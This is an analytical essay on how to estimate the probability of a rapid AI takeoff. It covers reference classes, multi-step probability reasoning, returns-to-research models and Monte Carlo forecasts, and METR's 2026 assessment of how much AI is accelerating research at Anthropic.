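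He used human evolution as evidence that improvement need not get steadily harder. Natural selection applied roughly constant pressure to our ancestors, and each step towards human intelligence does not seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* adds that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our DNA, "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build technology, whereas developers do train for useful abilities and so should get some of the benefit earlier and more gradually. His reply weakens the case for a threshold more than it weakens the case for fast growth.

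Hanson and Yudkowsky each had a reasonable complaint about the other's evidence. Hanson's concepts had a long record, but no economy in that record had a workforce that could redesign itself. Yudkowsky's argument addressed such a workforce, but he had devised much of the theory himself, and nobody had tested it on other cases. Events have since undercut part of both forecasts. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write the first human-level AI by hand, and Hanson expected engineers to copy human brains into computers, but today's leading systems learned from data.

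### Choosing the class decides the answer

Yudkowsky later called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis". A LessWrong contributor had dismissed the whole subject, claiming that predictions of a new world have never come true. Hanson used a different reference class and reached a very different answer, and Yudkowsky offered a third.

| Reference class | Past cases | Prediction for AI |
|---|---|---|
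| Prophecies of a new world | Religious and utopian predictions | Nothing dramatic happens |
| Technological trends | 38 trends, 12 with a large, robust jump | A jump is possible but uncommon |
| Changes in economic growth | Farming and industry | The whole economy doubles every few weeks or months |
| Changes in how design happens | The origin of life and human intelligence | A far larger break than farming or industry |

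After the event, either side could say that AI had obviously belonged in its reference class. Hanson replied that he had never used a single extrapolation to end the discussion. He thought they should judge each person's concepts by how well they had worked elsewhere.

A forecaster who is unsure which reference class is right can give each one a weight. Suppose a class that implies a 2% chance of rapid takeoff gets a weight of 70%, and a class that implies 40% gets a weight of 30%. The combined probability is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 13%, almost all of it from the second class. Equal weights would raise it to 21%. The historical rates matter less in this example than the weights, which depend on an argument about how AI progress works.

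Growth has sped up enormously at least twice, which is evidence against the view that a large acceleration is impossible, but history cannot support a precise probability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed replacing analogies with explicit theories of how much ability a system gains by investing in its own improvement, and then using historical evidence to rule out some of these theories.

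### Multiplying the steps

Another approach is to break a rapid takeoff into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose it requires six steps: AI matches skilled researchers, developers hand most research over to it, its work produces better AI, these gains outpace the growing difficulty of the research, there is enough computing power, and nobody halts the process. If each step has a probability of 70%, the product is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

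The calculation is correct if each 70% already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People often judge each step separately, however, and then the answer is too low if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each step has a 90% chance, and if it is not, each has a 50% chance. Every step considered alone still has a probability of 70%, but the chance that all six happen is now:

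(0.9⁶ + 0.5⁶) / 2 ≈ 27%

The first five successes are evidence that the research is easy to automate, so by the sixth step the probability has risen from 70% to 88%.

The list may also omit other routes to a rapid takeoff, such as a new learning method that needs little computing power. If these routes have a combined probability of 15% and are independent of the first, the total becomes 1 − (0.73 × 0.85), or about 38%. The increase would be smaller if the routes tended to succeed in the same circumstances.

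In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Multiplying a 50% chance at each gave Trump about a 2% chance, and he won. One surprise does not prove that a forecast was bad, but a candidate who clears the early hurdles has shown strengths that help with the later ones. Yudkowsky has used the case to warn against what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. Someone who divided the same story into twelve steps at 70% each would get about 1%.

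The opposite mistake is to believe a story because its details are vivid. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this at a conference of professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break down. The second group gave higher figures, although its event could not be more likely than the first group's. The story was easier to believe because the invasion gave a reason for the break.

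Accounts of an intelligence explosion can have the same effect. "The AI improves itself, and each version improves the next" sounds like one event, but it contains most of the six steps above. Hanson called descriptions of a sudden takeoff "pretty hand-wavy" by the standards of research on economic growth. Listing the steps shows which ones are weak, if the forecaster makes each probability conditional on the earlier steps and looks for other routes to a takeoff before trusting the product of the probabilities.

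### How much evidence should the claim need?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the weak steps have received far too little support. His paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) addresses the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers this extraordinary because it requires growth to keep accelerating through many rounds of improvement, so he thinks it needs strong evidence at the outset.

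Thorstad then gives reasons to expect the growth to falter. Some, such as the growing difficulty of research, are frictions that Chan and colleagues also list. He adds that hardware eventually meets physical limits, and that large increases in computing power have tended to bring much smaller gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear growth in playing strength.

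Thorstad finds the main philosophical defences inadequate. David Chalmers, for instance, assumes that a more intelligent system will be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers supports this by noting that a modest difference in ability between an ordinary person and Alan Turing made a great difference in what each could design. Thorstad objects that this comparison cannot show that the relationship continues through generations of machines far more intelligent than any human.

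One reply is that whether the claim is extraordinary depends on the reference class. An economy that doubles in a month would be bizarre by the standards of the past century, but so was one that doubled in 15 years by the standards of farming societies. This reply has limited force, because two earlier accelerations do not show that AI will cause a third, or that a third would take less than a year.

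The argument about chess depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. On the usual scale, Elo, each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. AI's progress can likewise look slow or fast depending on the measure, and nobody knows which measure best tracks the ability to do AI research.

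The most important reply to Thorstad is that a rapid takeoff does not require everything he argues against. Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion requires years of progress in months, not unlimited growth or a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Improvement could stall after a few rounds and still leave governments very little time to react. A growing AI workforce might also speed up progress more than the increasing difficulty of research slows it down, but whether it would is an empirical question. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt anyone who is confident of an explosion on philosophical grounds alone, but his argument does not justify a probability close to zero.

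### From "we cannot know" to "it is unlikely"

Some sceptics base their case on how little anyone knows. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of so large a change, and that existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like every other future we can imagine. *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander's reply on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the fallacy as moving from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". If astronomers saw a vast alien spaceship approaching, nobody could predict what it would do, but that would be a poor reason to assume it was harmless.

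Cowen's argument is sound for specific predictions. The chance that a particular company will start a takeoff in a particular month is small because there are so many alternatives. Rapid takeoff, however, covers many companies, dates and technical routes, so its total probability need not be very small even if each detailed scenario is very improbable.

Ignorance does not support a high number either, because the result depends on how one divides the possibilities. Alexander suggests that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it 50%. Equal shares for "rapid takeoff" and "no rapid takeoff" give that figure, but equal shares for "rapid takeoff", "slow takeoff" and "no takeoff" give 33%. Dividing slow takeoffs into those lasting years and those lasting decades would reduce it to 25%, although nobody would have learned anything new about AI.

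## How do models of AI research produce a probability?

Yudkowsky wanted explicit theories, and economists already had a starting point in an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Most current models of an intelligence explosion adapt it. In these models, whether progress would keep speeding up once AI does the research depends on one number, r. The probability comes from the modellers' uncertainty about r and a few other inputs.

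### The feedback condition

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of computers can do with it. If A doubles, the same computers do twice as much. The central equation gives the speed at which A rises:

dA/dt = k · A^φ · R^λ

Here R is research effort and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort speeds up progress, and it is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.6, for example, doubling the effort makes progress only about 50% faster. The exponent φ (phi) describes how earlier progress affects later progress. At φ = 1, a constant research effort would keep software improving by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls over time as easy discoveries run out.

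While people do the research, R depends on how many of them developers hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of computers, R rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R, with a new constant c, gives:

dA/dt = c · A^(φ + λ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(φ + λ − 1). This increases as A increases if φ + λ is greater than 1, or in other words if λ is greater than 1 − φ. As long as φ is below 1, growth therefore accelerates when:

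r = λ / (1 − φ) > 1

This r is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, r is 1.2. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. With the same φ and λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% more time than the last.

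Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the same condition with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, after which the same computers can run two copies of the AI. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, then about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. In theory, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In reality, r would fall below 1 as software approached its physical limits, and progress would slow.

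The speed of a takeoff depends on how fast progress is when the feedback begins as well as on r, so a takeoff can be rapid even if r misses the threshold, or slow even if r passes it. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. In the two cases above, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times more efficient, then take 7.5 months when r is 1.2 and 14 months when r is 0.8. If the first doubling takes six months instead, ten doublings take almost four years even with r at 1.2. A forecast of rapid takeoff therefore requires estimates of both r and the initial speed of progress.

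### Estimating r

Modellers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought collected estimates from several fields, most of them by the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of game-playing AI | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
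| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is especially rough. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision, where the 90% range for r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which allows for either acceleration or a fizzle. Chan and colleagues cite more recent work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which has central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

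Forethought then raises its figures by up to a factor of two because better training combines with other improvements, such as better ways of prompting a model or letting it use tools. It raises them by perhaps another factor of two because efficiency measurements miss new abilities, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. Finally, it lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made the past discoveries while their computing power was growing, and Forethought's model assumes a fixed supply. All three adjustments are judgements, and without the last one acceleration would be nearly certain rather than about as likely as not.

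Even the basic measurements are uncertain enough to give very different values of r. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that under steady growth r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They cite estimates that staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so it is reasonable to suppose that research effort triples each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. They also cite two estimates of how fast the whole process of building AI has become more efficient, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year. The first is 1.8 doublings and gives an r of about 1.1, just above the threshold. The second is 3.3 doublings and gives an r of about 2.1, far above it.

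Readers also need to check which definition of r a paper uses. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord defines r as the exponent φ + λ. In the accelerating example above, his r would be 1.1 and Forethought's would be 1.2. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but any other value of r means something different under each.

### Counting simulated futures

To get a probability from the equation, a modeller gives each uncertain input a range and decides how likely each part of the range is. A computer then picks a value for every input, runs the equation forward and records whether the result meets the chosen definition of a rapid takeoff. It repeats this thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. If 2,500 of 10,000 simulated futures meet the definition, the model's probability is 25%.

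The 25% is a credence rather than a frequency, because the modeller chose the ranges. The result also depends on how the modeller spreads probability across each range. If every value of r between 0.5 and 2 is equally likely, r exceeds 1 in 67% of simulations. If r is instead as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2, it exceeds 1 in only half of them. The historical data don't show which distribution is right.

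Tom Davidson produced an influential early model of this kind, based on computing power, for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023. He guessed how much computation it would take to train an AI that could do every cognitive task, about 10^36 operations with 2022 methods, and how much less it would take to train one that could do 20% of them. The model then simulated spending, chip design and software research as AI took over more of the work. Davidson measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years, with about a 25% chance that it would take less than one. This period starts well before human-level AI and ends close to it, so it differs from a takeoff that begins at human level.

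Later work narrowed the question to software alone. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that AI has fully automated AI research and simulate what happens next. They vary three main inputs: how much automation speeds up progress at first, the value of r (from about 0.4 to 3.6), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years.

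Both figures are conditional on full automation, so the unconditional probabilities are lower. Three years of progress is also a modest threshold, because software that advanced that far could be very disruptive without being far beyond human ability in everything.

The estimate of software's limits is the weakest of the three inputs. The authors asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain an AI could become, then asked others to review the answers. In a comment on the paper, one author, apparently Davidson, accepts the criticism that the real uncertainty is far wider than the simulation allows. A wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. It would have less effect on the chance of passing three years of progress, because most simulations that get that far are still far from a limit at that point.

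The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has used two methods. Its first takeoff forecast split the path to superintelligence into stages, estimated how long people would need to complete each stage without AI's help, and divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. If a stage would take people 20 years and AI makes research 40 times faster, the stage takes six months. This method is easy to follow, but few people have any basis for estimating how long each stage would take without AI.

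The group's later model replaces those guesses with a simulation of research. In the simulation, AI first automates coding, which lets developers run more experiments. AI then improves at taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by the quality of these choices, so progress can accelerate on a fixed set of computers if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The simplest version of Forethought's model lacks this route to acceleration, but including it requires an estimate of taste, which is very hard to measure.

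### Which input matters most

The table shows how sensitive such results can be. It gives the probability that software becomes a thousand times more efficient within a year, for different lengths of the first doubling. The calculation uses the simple version of the equation, in which researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). If efficiency kept doubling every six months, which is Forethought's estimate of the current pace, a thousandfold gain would take five years. The two columns use Forethought's ranges for r with and without the correction for fixed hardware. Within each range, r follows a log-uniform distribution, which means it is equally likely to fall in any interval that spans a doubling.

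| First doubling takes | r between 0.5 and 2 | r between 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 54% | 100% |
| 2 months | 35% | 85% |
| 4 months | 0% | 39% |

Doubling every value of r adds between 39 and 50 percentage points, and halving the length of the first doubling adds between 15 and 46. In this example r has the larger effect, but the length of the first doubling matters nearly as much. Only the top two rows fit Forethought's guess that full automation would bring the doubling time down to a month or two.

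The columns differ only because of the correction for fixed hardware. To see why two modellers disagree about an intelligence explosion, it therefore makes sense to look first at what each assumes about research without new computers.

### Can research continue without more computers?

AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, and experiments need computing power. A million extra AI researchers would help little if they all had to wait for the same machines. Past estimates of r mostly leave out this constraint. The computer vision estimate, for instance, counts only researchers, so it attributes to them discoveries that a growing supply of computers helped them make.

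To see how much this might matter, suppose research effort depends on both AI labour and experiments, R = L^a · E^(1 − a), where L is labour, E is the number of useful experiments and a is labour's share. If L grows with A but E stays fixed, R grows only as A^a, and the condition for acceleration changes from r > 1 to a · r > 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing major models. If a were also a third, r would have to exceed 3, and most of Forethought's range, even uncorrected, is below that. If experiments and labour could not replace each other at all, effort would stop growing once there were enough AI researchers to use all the computers.

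Forethought has a good reply, which is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. An advance that lets a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3 also lets everyone with a laptop experiment at that scale. If the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to A, then R does too, and the condition is again r > 1. AI researchers might also get more out of each experiment by catching errors before it starts and stopping it once the result is clear.

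This reply works only if small experiments remain informative as the largest models grow. A discovery that helps a small model may not help a large one. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, but predicting how a known method will perform at scale is easier than discovering which new method will work.

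Fixed hardware could also make returns diminish faster than they did in the historical data. Each increase in computing power has let researchers try previously untestable ideas, and the first ideas at a new scale may have been the easy ones. With a fixed supply of computers, researchers would no longer get these new sets of ideas to try. Forethought raises this objection to its own argument, and it is one reason for the lower range of r.

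Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour and computing power can replace each other in AI research, using changes in their relative cost. Their results were inconclusive. Developers could help settle the question by publishing how they divide their spending among researchers, experiments and AI that does research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on AI that does research.

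### How long does each generation take?

The equation treats improvement as continuous, with each discovery speeding up research immediately. Some discoveries can do this, but others have to wait until a developer trains a new model. To reach a thousandfold gain in a year, each generation must be about 5.6 times as efficient as the last if there are four generations, but only about 1.8 times as efficient if there is a new one every month.

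Forethought argues that retraining would delay an explosion more than prevent it. If training takes two months and researchers make it 30 times more efficient, the developer can train the next model in about 20 days with ten times as much effective computing power. The delays keep shrinking if each round shortens training. Developers can also improve an existing model instead of starting again, by training it further or giving it better tools. Nobody knows how much progress these shortcuts could sustain.

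In the usual equation, capability reaches infinity in a finite time whenever r exceeds 1. Ord's 2026 paper shows that this result depends on assuming that feedback takes no time. Ord calls the time taken to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period, so capability stays finite however much each generation gains. Capability can reach infinity only if both the generation times shrink fast enough for an endless series of them to fit into a finite period and the gains add up without limit. Generation times that halve at every step shrink fast enough, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on do not.

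This matters even though nobody expects infinite capability, because it affects what happens well before that point. Ord thinks AI progress could plausibly accelerate at first as machines replaced people in the loop, then settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once generation times could fall no further, and finally level off. A model with continuous feedback would be roughly right about the first phase but would overstate growth in the second.

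Ord's argument is a good reason to lower the probability of the most extreme takeoffs, such as one over a weekend, but a much weaker reason to lower the probability of one that lasts a year. If AI made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, society would face ten years of progress every year. Ord says that slower forms of growth could still be dangerous.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

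The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. At present people still do part of it, so a gain in AI capability raises research effort by less. To account for this, Cunningham and colleagues multiply r by two other quantities: the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1%. If the product exceeds 1, progress can keep accelerating without more people or computers. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. In the simple model above, the two added quantities multiply to exactly 1, so the condition is again r > 1.

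They apply the condition to current systems using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They calculate that a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, or around 60% of what is needed. They describe the calculation as rough and say the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out reaching the threshold soon.

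The technologist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical, calculating in September 2026 that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He also points to a gap between benchmarks and real research. According to OpenAI's internal records, its models complete research tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time, whereas in METR's tests Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ and that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

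To reach the threshold, the loop needs to be about 1.7 times as strong by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, and at least five times as strong by Naam's. How much this difference matters for a forecast depends on how quickly the loop is strengthening. If its strength doubled every year, it would reach the threshold in nine months by the first estimate and in 2.3 to 3.3 years by the second. If its strength barely changed, the wait would be long by either estimate. Naam also doubts that self-improvement will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough, which is a stronger reason for scepticism than his estimate of the loop's current strength.

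A weak feedback loop today could also become strong once AI research is fully automated. If people still do the hardest tenth of the work, speeding up the other nine tenths can make the whole at most ten times faster. Automating the last tenth removes that limit. Current measurements are therefore better evidence about when acceleration might begin than about how strong it would eventually be. They do show that AI's present contribution to research falls short of the threshold, which Chan and colleagues accept, though they expect the gap to narrow.

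### What the simulations take for granted

A simulation varies the numbers in an equation but keeps the equation's form fixed. Most of these models assume that r stays constant until software approaches its limits. Ord shows that past data cannot confirm this assumption, because whether growth eventually becomes explosive depends on how progress responds to capability at every future level, and researchers can only measure the levels AI has already passed. A measured r above 1 is evidence for an explosion and one below 1 is evidence against it, but equations that fit the same data can give different results at higher levels of capability.

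Using a single number for AI's ability requires another assumption, that AI improves at different kinds of work together. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI might become very good at making algorithms more efficient, where a computer can check each result, but improve much more slowly at work that is harder to judge. The feedback loop would then accelerate without producing AI far beyond human ability in general. A simulation that counts doublings of software efficiency would record a rapid takeoff even though none had happened by the usual definition.

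Even within AI research, automation may help with some tasks far more than others. Suppose a model's training costs come equally from two processes, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, because the other process costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve whatever is holding it back. A spurt could be long enough to count as a rapid takeoff or short enough to pass almost unnoticed, and an equation with only one kind of software cannot distinguish these cases.

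Other omissions make the estimates too low. Software-only models hold hardware fixed, but a company whose AI was improving quickly would earn more money and buy more chips. This feedback is slower than software research, so it would probably matter more to a takeoff over several years than to one over several months. It could still sustain progress after the gains from software research alone had begun to slow.

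The inputs may also be related in ways that a simulation leaves out. Forethought notes that if full automation comes soon, software is likely to be further from its limits, so r is more likely to be above 1 when the feedback begins. A modeller who draws the date of automation and the value of r independently will therefore underestimate the chance that progress accelerates after early automation.

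Finally, most of these models describe what would happen if nobody intervened. Forethought says so and suggests that companies could agree to take specific precautions before letting AI speed up software progress beyond some limit, such as five times the recent pace. Governments might also restrict automated research, or public alarm might lead developers to slow down. To predict what will actually happen, forecasters have to multiply the model's probability by the chance that no such intervention succeeds, which they cannot calculate from equations for software research.

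Running more simulations does not solve any of these problems. Ten thousand runs are enough to estimate the share of rapid takeoffs to within about one percentage point, but they all use the same equation. Someone who adopts a result of 25% as their own probability is assuming that the equation is right, and should allow separately for the chance that it is wrong.

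## What can measurements from inside a laboratory add?

Modeling AI research requires an estimate of how much AI already speeds it up. Developers hold the records that could supply this estimate, so outsiders have mostly had to infer it from released products and company statements. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let staff from METR examine its internal records. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

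METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, how much computing power went into training, past gains in efficiency, headcount, and internal surveys of how much AI helped each team. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The interviews left out especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion about that division.

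### From test scores to a rate of progress

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 and divided that rate by the rate before then. This ratio, the acceleration factor, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR therefore says that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year.

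That interval reflects scatter in the scores but not uncertainty about the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports how much the result varies when METR changes the method or the set of models.

| Estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, with the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
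| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

The 1.7 comes from the technical document that Anthropic published with a model called Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

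The unreleased models affect both the number and its interpretation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models' scores alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. For example, if an index normally rises by 10 points a year and a new method adds 9 more in one year, growth that year is 1.9 times the usual rate. If growth returns to 10 points the next year, there has been a discontinuity but no lasting acceleration. Thezvi says the internal models' scores kept climbing steeply after the jump, which counts against this explanation, though the evidence covers only three models over a few months.

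The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is harder to reconcile with the rest. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may owe less to training aimed at benchmarks than other companies' models do. The first explanation would shrink the result, because METR divides by the earlier rate of progress. If an index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, the acceleration factor is 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.5 points, the factor is 1.4, even though the later rate is the same. METR lists an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

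The start of the baseline period matters too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A new kind of model can therefore raise the pace even if people do all the research. Reasoning models appeared in late 2024, partway through METR's baseline for its overall judgement, March 2024 to October 2025, so some of the measured change could be a delayed effect of that invention.

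METR's range of 1.3 to 3 reflects its staff's judgment and is not a second confidence interval. They considered the index together with everything else they had seen, and said they would not be surprised by a true value near either end. They disagreed, but most of those on the project settled on about two. They thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research keeps getting harder and depends on growing supplies of computing power. Their estimate is somewhat more convincing because it went against that expectation.

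### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR's estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", meaning those that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. A good reason to expect a difference is that developers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers and reward it for each correct answer, but nobody can reward good judgement about which research direction to pursue until the research is finished. Progress may therefore be fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain.

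Ramez Naam argued against runaway progress again in November 2026, this time using data from OpenAI and Google on real tasks. In September, he had pointed to a gap between benchmarks and real research. Data on real tasks are better evidence about feedback than benchmark scores, because AI speeds up research only through the work it completes.

However, a gap between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks does not show that the rate of improvement is unchanged. Suppose the longest task a model can reliably complete goes from one hour to three on a benchmark, and from five minutes to 15 in a real laboratory. The benchmark greatly overstates the model's ability, but ability has tripled by both measures. To contradict METR, someone would need to show that performance on real tasks at Anthropic had risen no faster in the past year than before. Data from OpenAI and Google can make that more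 or less plausible but can't establish it, because the three companies use different models and may be accelerating at different rates.

Benchmarks can also understate progress. In August, Anthropic described an internal system called Model 2, which scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on AECI. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calculates that this is about a month of progress. Yet Model 2 scored much higher than the earlier Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. If Anthropic built Model 2 mainly for research, as thezvi suspects, a general index would miss much of the improvement most relevant to an intelligence explosion. METR also found that AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. Models now get nearly full marks on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further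 improvement.

Anthropic's and Epoch AI's indexes may disagree partly because they contain different mixes of tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other multi-step tasks, while difficult mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's. He gives Anthropic's index more weight because he thinks coding skill matters more for starting a feedback loop. This is reasonable for judging whether AI can speed up AI research, but the emphasis on coding makes the index a worse guide to how soon AI will transform the rest of the economy.

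### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

An acceleration is evidence of feedback only if AI caused it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. It is confident that the growth of training compute, a traditional source of better models, did not speed up, though that leaves other explanations, such as better training data or a good run of ideas. Interviews and internal surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. But METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. METR weighed these considerations informally to reach the 80% figure.

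The 80% is AI's share of the increase in speed. If progress is now twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 times the old rate. Without AI, progress would run at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the acceleration factor is only 1.3, AI adds 0.24 times the old rate, and if it is 3, AI adds 1.6 times the old rate. AI's contribution could therefore vary almost sevenfold within METR's range, even if the 80% is exactly right.

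The factor of 1.7 is consistent with Anthropic's August risk report. In it, the company stated that AI made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR nevertheless judged that the public version of the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

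AI still helps mostly by assisting people. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". Models of an intelligence explosion, however, describe what happens once AI does all the research. When AI only makes each researcher faster, the company still depends on how many researchers it has and how quickly they can make decisions.

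### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the index shows. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because one person's gain differs from the whole company's.

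Both figures could still be accurate. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work of developing a model 12 times faster and leaves the other 45% unchanged. Development then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time, so it is only about twice as fast. The unchanged part might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding what to try next. Someone who works only on the faster part would correctly report a twelvefold gain.

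People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In its 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. But they took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

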